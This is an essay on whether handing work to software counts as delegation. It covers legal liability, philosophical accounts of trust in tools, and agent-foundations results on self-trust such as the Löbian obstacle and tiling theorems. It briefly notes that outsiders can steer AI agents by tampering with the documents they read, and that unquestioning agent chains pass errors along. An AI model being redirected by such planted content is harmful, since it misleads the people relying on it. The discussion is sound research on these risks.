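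Practising lawyers seem to expect courts to agree that software is not a separate legal actor. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's note, observes that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* notes that the Indian Contract Act of 1872, like American law, defines an agent as a person. Desai and Riedl cite a dissenting 2025 paper by Goldstein and Salib, which argues that artificial general intelligence is coming soon and that the law should then treat such software as it treats humans.

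Computer scientists have started to describe responsibility in similar terms. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that delegation is more than splitting a task into parts, because it "necessitates the assignment of responsibility and authority". They also allow delegation to a model without notable agency, so someone other than the delegate must be able to hold the responsibility.

They show why this matters in long chains of AI agents. If each agent carries out any request that does not trigger its safety filters, a small misunderstanding can pass from one to the next with no "responsible actor" to stop it. They want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a human, more like the clerk who queries four hundred loaves of bread. But the program would still have nothing to lose if it failed to ask, whereas the clerk could lose his job.

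Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a workshop paper from September 2026, comes closest to extending the full idea of delegation to software. It describes delegation in organisations as a grant of discretionary authority that redistributes responsibility, and applies this to AI systems that book restaurants or buy tickets in the background. Mateescu considers such delegation legitimate if users authorise it, limit its scope, can follow what the system did, can interrupt or revise it, and keep the skills they need to supervise. All five conditions are about the user, and none requires the system to accept anything. They would work equally well as rules for using a powerful tool, and they don't specify who receives the redistributed responsibility.

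Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, asks why handing work to software should be any different, given that people already rely on colleagues whose brains they cannot inspect. He gives four reasons:

- Responsibility attaches to people by default. Others can question or punish a colleague who approved a change, whereas an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged for that.
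- People work at a pace that meetings and audits can keep up with, and AI agents do not.
- Outsiders can steer an AI agent by tampering with the documents it reads, which is easier than manipulating a colleague.
- People often admit that they are unsure, while AI systems sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds.

Dykstra does not claim that delegating to people is safe. His points about steering and uncertainty concern current AI systems and hardly apply to a billing program that only multiplies and adds, but his point about responsibility applies to both. An organisation can address the problem of responsibility without changing the software, by naming a person who must answer for what the software does.

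### A fault the user could not have found

Suppose the shopkeeper replaces her program with one from a software company. She tries it on fifty old bills and gets the right total every time. But a bug makes the program ignore payments received on 29 February. A café that paid that day appears to be in arrears, so the program blocks its credit, and the café cannot get the bread and milk it needs to open the next morning.

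The shopkeeper must correct the bill, but it is less clear who should pay for the café's lost day. If responsibility always stays with the user, the shopkeeper pays for a bug that no reasonable check would have revealed. If she is liable only for carelessness, as in the claim against Air Canada, she may owe nothing and the café bears the loss. Either way, the software company pays nothing, although it was best placed to find the bug.

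Defenders of the view can reply that the law may make the company pay without treating its program as an agent. If a van's brakes fail because of a manufacturing defect, the manufacturer may be liable, and nobody concludes that the driver delegated the braking to the brakes. Roger Clarke quotes an older proposal from the Australian Law Reform Commission to make the "production enterprise" liable for losses that goods caused by being in an unsafe condition. The term covered everyone involved in making the goods and putting them on the market. The proposal aimed to make the price of goods reflect the losses they cause. This chain of firms is not usually a legal person, so the proposal also defined a "primary defendant". Lawmakers can thus decide who pays for a faulty tool without looking for anyone who agreed to do its task.

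This answers the objection in principle, but the café might still get nothing. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms commonly do. Product liability law often covers injuries and damaged property but not lost trade, and it would be hard to argue that a billing error is unsafe. Where courts presume that computers work correctly, the café would first have to overcome that presumption. The reply also makes no difference to the program the shopkeeper wrote for herself, because she is both its maker and its user.

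Calling the program an agent would not help the café, since a program has no money. A company set up to own the program might have some, but the café could recover only what the company had. These gaps are therefore a reason to change the rules for makers, sellers and users, but not a reason to think a tool can bear responsibility.

These cases show that work and responsibility can go to different parties. The clerk does the sums and answers for them. With the bought program, the software does the sums, the shopkeeper answers to her customers for the bills, and the company answers to her for the software, so far as its contract and the law require. The company agreed to supply a program, not to work out what the café owed. Someone who thinks a delegate must both do the work and answer for it will conclude that the shopkeeper has no delegate. Falcone and Castelfranchi can accept the same facts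 about liability and still call the program a weak delegate, because their conditions for weak delegation don't include who answers for the result.

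## What is trusted when a tool is trusted

Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the shopkeeper as trusting her billing program, because they count her beliefs about what it can and will do as trust. Most philosophers of trust ask for more than that. Some hold that nobody can trust a program at all. Others think that people trust programs in much the way they trust their own memory, or that the trust really goes to whoever wrote the program. (In agent foundations, "trust" can also mean having no wish to modify another agent, which is a separate matter.)

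### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier began the modern debate in 1986 by separating trust from reliance. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* retells one of her cases, in which someone walks past a lecturer's door every day at five minutes to noon, and the lecturer starts to treat this as the signal to go and teach. If nobody passes one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no complaint. If the other person had promised to knock and then didn't, the lecturer could feel betrayed. Baier held that a person trusts only where feeling betrayed, or at least let down, would be the right response to failure. On this account, the owner of an alarm clock relies on it but doesn't trust it, because she would be disappointed if it broke but not betrayed.

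According to Baier, trusting people means relying on their goodwill, and a clock has none. In 1996 Karen Jones drew the more general conclusion that people can rely on machinery but can trust "only agents, natural or artificial" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). She understood having a will broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. The word "artificial" also allows for a machine that is an agent, so her view excludes the billing program because it lacks a will, not because somebody made it.

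Relying on someone's goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley therefore replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. She imagines a colleague who regularly misjudges quantities and brings too much lunch to work, and a friend who eats the leftovers. The friend relies on the colleague for lunch but does not trust the colleague to bring it. But if the two have talked about tomorrow's lunch in a way that commits the colleague to bringing it, the friend can reasonably expect an apology when the colleague brings none.

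Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes another of Hawley's comparisons, between a person who carelessly breaks a vase and a shelf that collapses under one. The owner may demand an apology from the person, but it would be silly to demand one from the shelf. Similarly, the clerk, unlike the program, made a commitment when he took the job. So the shopkeeper can trust the clerk but only rely on the program, even if she thinks the program is more likely to be right.

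Hawley's account also makes it impossible to distrust a program. She took distrusting someone to mean believing they have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. A shopkeeper who has seen the program make three errors and gone back to her calculator does not distrust it in this sense, because it never had a commitment. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, counts this as a neglected drawback of restricting trust to agents. The drawback may be small, since the shopkeeper can still warn people that the program is unreliable.

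Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, objects to Baier's test, arguing that resentment and betrayal are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. She might trust her daughter to boil water for the pasta before guests arrive, but if the daughter forgets, dinner is ten minutes late and nobody feels betrayed. A demanding parent may also feel betrayed by a child's poor marks without having trusted the child to get good ones. Nguyen adds that broken commitments often cause anger without betrayal, as when a university's payroll department makes a mistake.

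A defender of Baier can reply that the test concerns which response would be appropriate, regardless of what people feel. But people who say that a climbing rope betrayed them presumably think their response is appropriate, so applying the test restates the disagreement without settling it.

A better reason to reserve the word "trust" for agents is that trusting people can change how they behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend a teenager the car, expecting that he may well abuse their trust but hoping that it will make him more responsible in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it never works on a program. Viehoff accepts this as a practical reason to distinguish trusting people from relying on them. He also thinks that another, equally useful distinction may apply to objects.

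### The climbing rope

Nguyen accepts that people trust one another in the ways Baier and Hawley described, but he thinks people can also have another form of trust, towards things. A novice climber halfway up a wall knows that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, and her life already depends on this one, but she cannot stop worrying about it. She relies on the rope without trusting it. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and concentrates on the climb. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has beginners jump off repeatedly from a little above their last anchor point until they are bored. They already had good evidence that the rope would hold, but the practice enables them to stop questioning it.

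On this account, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Nguyen models this attitude on Richard Holton's theory of resolutions and gives it two layers, a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will perform and a disposition to deflect questions about whether to accept it. Because of the second disposition, one uneven paving stone does not make a walker start testing every step, though strong enough evidence would. To distrust something is to question it actively, as people do with icy ground. A person can also be neutral, like a hiker who does not think about the path but will look down as soon as it gets bumpy.

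Nguyen argues that people need this attitude because they have too little attention to question everything they depend on. The attitude does not have to be blind, since someone can investigate a rope thoroughly and then decide to stop questioning it. Trust is also compatible with general doubts. A psychologist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory as long as she does not question her particular memories of breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment.

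The shopkeeper has posted an old program's totals for ten years without verifying them. On this account, she trusts the program if she has settled into not asking whether the totals are right. If she worries every month but never finds time to check, she only relies on it.

Nguyen also explains why people can feel betrayed by an object, starting with their own parts. Someone whose memory begins to fail, or whose hands begin to shake, may well speak of betrayal, although a memory has no goodwill and makes no promises. The memory was an integrated part of how the person functions, and it has stopped working as one. Nguyen calls the reaction alienation, "a type (or at least close neighbor) of betrayal". People can come to feel the same about external things that they have built into their thinking and movement, such as a walking stick or a phone. Even the ground is part of how they walk. They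 still have to rely on it after an earthquake, but one survivor whom Nguyen quotes described the experience as "the ultimate treachery". In his view, people make a thing part of their own agency by not questioning it, which is why its failure hurts more than an ordinary disappointment. He does not think that the rope or the ground deserves moral criticism.

Nguyen's own example of a bookshelf conflicts with this argument. He says that if his shelf collapsed, he would be deeply annoyed but would not feel betrayed, because he has not integrated the shelf into his agency. But most people never question whether their shelves will hold, so by his definition they trust them. Either trust does not always bring the possibility of betrayal, or trust requires integration as well as not questioning. Requiring integration would fit his examples better, but it would make the billing program a doubtful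 case, because the shopkeeper runs it once a month and hardly uses it the way she uses her hands. Nguyen says that he is only modestly confident in the details. His distinction between the two climbers would hold even if the comparison with betrayal failed.

### The notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a bolder claim about tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They pointed to four features of the case:

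- Otto always has the notebook with him and rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were less sure that the last feature was necessary.

Otto's automatic endorsement is close to Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, but Nguyen's trust does not require the other features of Otto's case. Nguyen and his spouse share an online shopping list, and whoever is in the shop buys everything on it. He trusts the list even though it includes items that his spouse added and he has never considered. Nguyen also says that his argument does not require objects to literally become part of anyone's mind. The shopkeeper can therefore trust the billing program even though it would be a poor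 candidate for being part of her mind, since she consults it only once a month and has never seen the totals before.

If trusting a tool makes it part of its user's agency, the user seems to have no second party to delegate to. That would support the lawyers who say that the shopkeeper does the billing herself with better equipment. But Nguyen also writes that this kind of trust "outsources our agency", because other people may control the tool. Google could change what he buys by adding or deleting items on his shopping list, whereas no company can alter his hands. The comparison with body parts therefore works better for a program that the shopkeeper wrote and keeps on her own computer than for one that a supplier can alter without telling her.

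### Ladders and hinges

Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, agrees with Nguyen that people really do trust inanimate objects. According to Viehoff, Tallant thinks this trust is a mistake because it credits the object with the features of an agent, and a fully informed person would talk of trusting a ladder only as a metaphor. This may be right about an office worker who shouts at a printer, but it is less convincing about climbers, who can know exactly what a rope is and still rely on it without a thought. Nguyen warns against a different mistake, gullibility, which for him includes building new technology into one's life too readily. A person can do that without believing that the technology has a mind.

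Coliva thinks that philosophers should stop analysing trust as reliance plus something else. She draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares certain propositions, such as that the earth has existed for a very long time, to the hinges on which a door turns. People do not normally investigate these propositions, because their other investigations depend on them. Coliva calls people's unquestioning reliance on hinges "hinge trust". She regards it as trust in its basic form, which people also have towards their senses, textbooks and artefacts. Children must trust adults before they can learn what would count as a reason to trust or distrust anyone, so she argues that trust cannot depend on a belief about another person's commitments. Promises and goodwill can give people reasons to trust, but they are not part of what trust is.

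In an example close to the shopkeeper's situation, Wittgenstein does a calculation without doubting that the figures on the paper stay the same, and he trusts his memory throughout. If the shopkeeper rechecks a bill by hand, she too depends on the paper, her memory and her multiplication tables. If she reads the program's code instead, she depends on the compiler that translated it for the machine, and Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can itself hide tampering. She has to leave something unquestioned, but that doesn't mean she should trust the program without checking it. Coliva accepts this, and thinks that parents hiring a babysitter should start from a neutral position, check references, and only then trust, because so much is at stake.

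Coliva and Nguyen disagree about reliance. Suppose a driver has no other way to travel, so he takes a car he knows is faulty. In Coliva's view, he neither trusts the car nor relies on it, but merely uses it and runs the risk. That seems right in this case, since the driver does not expect the car to work properly. The novice climber, however, expects the rope to hold and acts on that expectation, but she keeps questioning it. Most of these philosophers would call what she is doing reliance, and it is useful to have a word for it.

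### Trust in the makers

When a phone fails, its owner may feel betrayed. Sanford Goldberg argued in 2017, as Nguyen reports, that reactions to designed objects have a moral tone because people are willing to hold the designers to account. On this view, an owner who seems to feel betrayed by the phone actually feels betrayed by its manufacturer.

Fossa (2019), in *«I Don’t trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, reaches a similar view by considering delegation. He observes that people's relations with artificial agents consist mostly of giving tasks to technological products. He thinks "reliance" describes the direct relation between user and product more accurately than "trust". But because people act through these products, trust can pass through them, from users to those who design, manufacture, sell and deploy them. Fossa therefore accepts that people delegate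 tasks to something they do not trust, and Baier and Hawley could accept this too.

This view explains why a fault in bought software can feel like a wrong. When the bug about 29 February blocked the café's credit, the shopkeeper could reasonably think that the software company had let her down, because it had undertaken to supply a working program. But the maker is a company, which complicates the explanation. *Trusting groups* (Bennett 2023) explains that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If she was right, the shopkeeper can trust particular people at the company, but she may merely rely on the company itself, as she relies on the program. Jones, who allowed that firms have wills, would see no difficulty in trusting the company.

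Nguyen has two objections to the idea that trust in a tool is always trust in its makers. One is that some artefacts are beyond their makers' understanding or control. Engineers build machine-learning systems whose inner workings they cannot explain, and social networks have developed in ways their owners did not intend. This objection is not decisive, because a user can trust a company to test a product it cannot fully explain, and to keep it off the market if the tests go badly. Users may also blame a company for selling something it did not understand.

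His example of an old rope is more persuasive. A climber deciding whether to use it wants to know how much wear and abuse this rope has had, and even an excellent manufacturer's reputation does not tell her that. Programs do not wear out, but they can go out of date. If the tax rate rises and the shopkeeper forgets to enter the new one, her bills will be wrong although the company did its work perfectly. And if she wrote the program herself, trusting its maker would mean trusting her earlier self. She may be sure that she was careful five years ago and still wonder whether the program works on her new computer.

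Philip Nickel's account, as Viehoff describes it, combines trust in the tool with blame for the maker. Nickel was writing about medical AI, such as a diagnostic system that a hospital gives discretion over something important. The hospital trusts the system itself, meaning that it expects the system to serve its purpose. If the system fails, blame goes to the designer. The account can cover old ropes, because a rope can fail to serve its purpose when no designer is at fault. It applies less clearly to the billing program, which has hardly any discretion.

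### When to stop checking

Checking the clerk takes time, and too much of it can also wear away trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home after work, but secretly follows him to make sure. If people can rely on tools but cannot trust them, the shopkeeper's checks on her program cannot damage trust. She should keep checking it as long as the errors she is likely to find would cost her more than the checking does.

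On Nguyen's account, the shopkeeper should consider how much attention checking takes, since a program saves her little effort if she questions every total. But he also warns that errors spread easily between things people have connected without checks. If the program's totals go straight into reminder letters and credit limits, one wrong figure can do damage in several places before anyone sees it. His distinction between general and particular doubts suggests a compromise in which she tests the program thoroughly every January and whenever something changes, and accepts each month's totals in between. Once she is used to not questioning the program, though, she may dismiss small signs of trouble, such as one customer's complaint. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence, could make this worse.

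Coliva's rough rule is that distrust becomes rational after repeated failures, or one serious failure, in conditions where people would normally rely on the thing. Someone whose eyes mislead her in a dark room has no reason to distrust her eyesight in general. Likewise, a garbled bill after a power cut is little evidence against the program. But the rule is too lenient when a program fails on ordinary records. If the clerk makes one slip in a normal month, he may well not repeat it, but a bug in the program will recur, so a single unexplained wrong total is enough reason to stop and look at the code.

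Someone who thinks that trusting a tool means trusting its makers will want different evidence, such as how the company tests its software and how quickly it fixes bugs. This evidence matters most when a program updates itself. Ten years of correct totals are evidence about the versions that produced them, so after a major update the shopkeeper may have little evidence except the company's reputation until she tests the program again. But the company's reputation is not evidence that her own tax table is up to date.

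### Whom to blame

If nobody can trust a tool, nobody can blame one either, so a person has to take the blame. Nguyen allows people to reproach a tool that fails them, but the reproach is not moral, and the shopkeeper's feeling of alienation does not compensate the café. So even someone convinced that people trust the tool itself needs a separate account of who should answer for its failures. Goldberg and Fossa point to the makers, which is often right when bought software has a bug but wrong when a climber uses a rope long after she should have thrown it away.

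Word choice can affect how carefully people check a tool and whom they hold responsible. Viehoff reports that several critics see talk of trust in AI as a way to promote the products, reduce healthy scepticism and draw attention away from monitoring and regulation. He thinks it would not matter whether "trust" covered tools if everyone used the word in the same way and knew what they were doing, but in practice they do not. A seller who calls a program trustworthy may mean only that it passed some tests, while the buyer takes the word as a commitment. Before relying on it, the buyer should ask which tests the program passed and who will pay if it goes wrong.

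## The view that building a tool and building a successor are one problem

Baier, Hawley and Nguyen start from people's reliance on other people and ask whether it extends to tools, while researchers in agent foundations start from an agent's reliance on its later self. If the shopkeeper decides on Monday to add up the bills on Friday, she is counting on her Friday self to remember, and to still care whether the totals are right. She could also train a successor to take over the shop, or write the billing program. On this view, she is doing the same thing in all three cases. She arranges part of the world to serve her goals later, and she needs to know whether it will.

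### One environment

Demski and Garrabrant write that traditional models of rational choice treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. Such an agent acts on the world from outside and never has to reason about its own parts. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, liken this to Cartesian dualism, the idea that the mind is a non-physical substance outside the body. In their model, an action determines both what happens in the outside world and what state the agent will be in afterwards. Rewriting its own code or leaving it alone is therefore the same sort of choice as moving a robot arm. The agent cannot assume that its future versions will behave well and has to convince itself of this, as it would with any other process it starts.

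Garrabrant argues from this picture that making a successor and preserving one's own goals are the same problem. *Robust Delegation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the belief that the problem comes in several forms "is itself a dualistic view", because it gives the future self a special status. Garrabrant accepts that the forms feel different to humans, who find it much easier to change themselves over time than to make a clone and change it. An agent made of software could do either by editing files.

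The argument seems to extend directly to tools, since the billing program is also part of the environment that the shopkeeper has shaped for her purposes. Garrabrant removes one reason for separating the cases, the idea that the self is special. But things in the same environment can raise different problems, as the rain and the tree someone shelters under do. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether the same things can go wrong with a program, a trained successor and the shopkeeper's own future self.

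### Vingean reflection

Building a tool and building a successor might share a difficulty, which is that the principal cannot foresee how the delegate will do the job. MIRI uses the term Vingean reflection for trusting that one's future self will apply its intelligence to one's goals, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. For example, someone visiting a new city may plan the drive in advance, but not every step. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, recounts that the editor John Campbell told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

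MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a longer paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains why an agent must think about smarter successors in abstract terms. An agent that could predict exactly what a successor would do would have to be just as intelligent. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and Yudkowsky (2016) says in *Vingean reflection* that this justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win. He adds that a chess player who decides to think for another minute similarly expects the next thoughts to help without knowing what they will be.

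Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that this belief is more than a collection of guesses about single moves. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but thinks Deep Blue is much more likely to win. If Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, it is probably a good one that the observer missed, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably bad.

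The same contrast gives a rough way to tell which tools call for Vingean reflection. An adding machine doesn't, because the shopkeeper knows the method and could work out any total herself given enough time. If a total surprises her, she suspects a wrong entry or a fault, since a sum has only one right answer and the machine cannot have found a better one. Arbital makes a similar exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play.

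If a shopkeeper's route planner sends her van the long way round the park, the planner may have a bug, or it may have found a quicker route that she had not thought of. When she bought it, she could judge how it compares routes, but not the routes themselves. A program that searches for proofs puts its user in the same position. The shopkeeper's difficulty comes from the search, whether or not she calls the planner an agent. Some people would, just as Arbital calls Deep Blue an agent.

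### A tool that finds proofs

Formal logic makes the difficulty precise. Suppose an agent maintains the shop's software and accepts only what it can prove in a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of set theory. The agent has a tool, the prover, that searches for proofs in T. Sometimes the prover finds a faster version of the billing program and a proof that the new version gives correct totals for any sales records.

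If the agent checks each proof, it does not need to trust the prover, because a proof that passes the check is a proof in T and the agent can accept its conclusion. Fallenstein and Soares design their model agent this way. An intelligent but not fully trusted component, the suggester, proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is missing or invalid.

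The problem arises when the agent wants to let the prover install new versions overnight without anyone checking them. The agent would first like to prove that every version the prover installs will be correct. By reading the prover's code, it can prove that the prover installs a version only if T contains a proof that the version is correct. To finish the argument, it needs a general rule that whatever T proves is true. Anyone who relies on T would presumably accept this rule, but T cannot contain it.

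The reason is a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in T". For any system T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable in T, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

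1. Suppose L has a proof. Then □L → P has a proof too, because L is equivalent to it. □L also has a proof, because T can confirm any actual proof of L. Together, these give a proof of P.
2. T can itself carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Combined with step 2, this means that T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
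5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

If T contained the rule □P → P for every P, it would therefore prove every P, including 0 = 1. The agent could then prove any billing program correct, even one that charged everybody double. If T is consistent, the agent cannot complete its argument and has to refuse an arrangement that looks obviously safe. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares derive it for an agent that wants to replace itself with a version that uses the same proof system. The overnight prover is an illustration and not one of their results, but the agent's argument is missing the same step.

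The agent can avoid the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger system than the prover does. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the rule that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same rule about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, but after seven rewrites the chain reaches T₀ and stops. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory and prefer an infinite sequence of systems, each of which can trust the next, but only for claims of a restricted form, such as that some checkable property holds at every future time.

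For a tool, the simple method works much better. An agent that reasons in T₁ can let a prover that uses T₀ run every night for years, because the prover never has to approve another prover. The chain matters again only if the prover is also allowed to install new versions of itself. The logic is the same for tools and successors, but most of the difficulty it creates is for agents that build successors.

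### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its later versions too readily can fail in the opposite way. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, its next version faces the same choice with the same code. The agent reasons that the next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed anyway. Either would be fine, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

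An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. The argument for waiting assumes that whatever T proves is true. The agent cannot make that assumption, so it presses the button. A good solution to the obstacle therefore has to let agents trust their successors without letting them put tasks off forever.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself remove the paradox. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that can consult an idealised oracle about the probable behaviour of other agents, including those that consult the same oracle. The oracle has to assign probability 1 to the claim that the present agent or a later one will press the button. But it can do so consistently even if no agent ever presses it, because at every step there is a later agent who might.

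Readers of the post objected that this requires an infinite chain of agents. If the chain has an end, the last agent has nobody to leave the button to and will press it. The paradox may also disappear if the agents discount the future, since a very late press would then be worth almost nothing. One reader found it hard to take infinite problems seriously. The best defence was that humans see at once that they must press the button, even in the infinite case, so a theory without this conclusion fails to capture how they reason.

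A single tool cannot procrastinate in this way, because it has nothing to leave its task to. Two tools can have a similar problem if each depends on the other. Suppose the author of a billing program leaves out a check on the tax rate because the accounts program has one, and the author of the accounts program later removes that check, assuming the billing program has its own. Neither program then checks the tax rate. This failure comes from the authors' reasoning rather than the programs', and it doesn't require an infinite chain.

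### Trust as having no wish to modify

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs, partly because Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other, a definition that does not mention goodwill or commitment. They apply it to agents at single moments of decision, so it covers the shopkeeper's attitude to her Friday self. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time.

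The definition depends on which modifications are possible. Under it, the shopkeeper would count as trusting her billing program even if she knew it was faulty, as long as every change she could make would make it worse. She could also question every total, and so not trust the program in Nguyen's sense, without wanting to change it.

Many agents would fail to trust themselves in this sense. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, and an agent following either of the two most popular decision theories would refuse. Before the toss, such an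 agent might therefore want to modify its later self so that it would pay. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) pays without being modified, because it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

The first theorem in *Understanding Trust* concerns a version called UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest expected utility. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and some of these actions may modify the agent. Suppose the shopkeeper is too soft on friends who owe her money, and can take a pill in January that will make her refuse them credit in March. Her effective policy produces the same behaviour without the modification. She swallows a sugar pill in January, which looks the same to everyone else, and refuses credit in March because that is her policy. To find an effective policy, one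 replaces each self-modifying action with an outwardly identical action that modifies nothing, changes the policy to include the behaviour that the modification would have forced, and repeats this until no self-modifications are left.

The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The world may punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked in another direction, but not for using one programming language rather than another. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

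- Let π be any self-modifying policy, and let eff(π) be its effective policy.
- Since eff(π) contains no self-modifications, its effective policy is itself, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
- The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
- So every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative without self-modification, and cannot be strictly better than all such alternatives.

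The theorem allows ties, so it does not show that the agent will not modify itself. Demski and colleagues also call the result "not very satisfying" because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation. A shopkeeper who decided in January what to do in every situation that could arise by December would not need to trust her later self, because she would have left it nothing to decide. The theorem likewise avoids the problem of Vingean reflection instead of solving it, and powerful agents cannot realistically work this way.

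The paper then turns to UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It wins $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again. A second theorem shows that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer self-modification if the agent faces no such traps, but the paper admits that this condition comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

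In the paper's third theorem, the agent knows that its other actions will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but not what those actions will be. This is genuine Vingean reflection, but it requires strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and may not force further self-modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice as well as if it already knew that choice, which the paper compares to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. The paper describes all these results as mathematical sketches.

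### Later results

*Communication & Trust*, Demski's follow-up manuscript from September 2025, drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. Instead, the agent believes that any action might disrupt its own computation. This is more realistic, since a robot that carries a kettle past its own circuits may damage them without deciding to modify itself. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

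Another paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption about the value of future choices by allowing the agent to misjudge that value by ε. It proves that this error does not grow through the argument, so if the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error tends to zero. The assumptions about how choices interact are also unnecessary if the agent commits to trying every combination of actions again and again, though less and less often, which an agent that acts only once cannot do.

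The proofs assume that the agent and its modified version share one system for forming beliefs. If a successor has its own system, part of the argument needs rewriting, and the paper leaves this as an open question. This complicates the claim that there is only one problem. An agent may have no deep reason to treat its future self specially, but so far the theorems are easier to prove for a future self than for a separately built successor.

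### What remains for a tool

*Robust Delegation* distinguishes building another agent from delegating to one's future self. An agent that builds another more directly faces the problem of value loading, which means giving the new agent the right goals. This is hard because the builder may be unable to specify exactly what it wants. MIRI's text adds that a successor might be malicious, but that the deeper problem is that nobody knows exactly what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious.

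A tool with a fixed function needs no values. To write the billing program, the shopkeeper has to specify how to calculate a bill, but not how much she cares about her customers, her profits and her evenings. She can still get the specification wrong, as she did when she forgot about returned goods, but she can correct that mistake by adding one rule. A search tool such as the route planner is harder to specify. If she asks for the shortest round, it may send the van down a lane that is too narrow. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to fail as a guide once someone optimises for it.

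The billing program does not face the successor's half of the problem, because it never has to interpret the shopkeeper. MIRI's text compares a capable successor to an adult trying to help a toddler who is confused about the world and has inconsistent wishes. The adult has to decide what the toddler really wants, and could easily lead the toddler to want something else. Tiling is also a minor issue for a program that cannot change itself, since its properties persist until somebody edits the code or the machine breaks.

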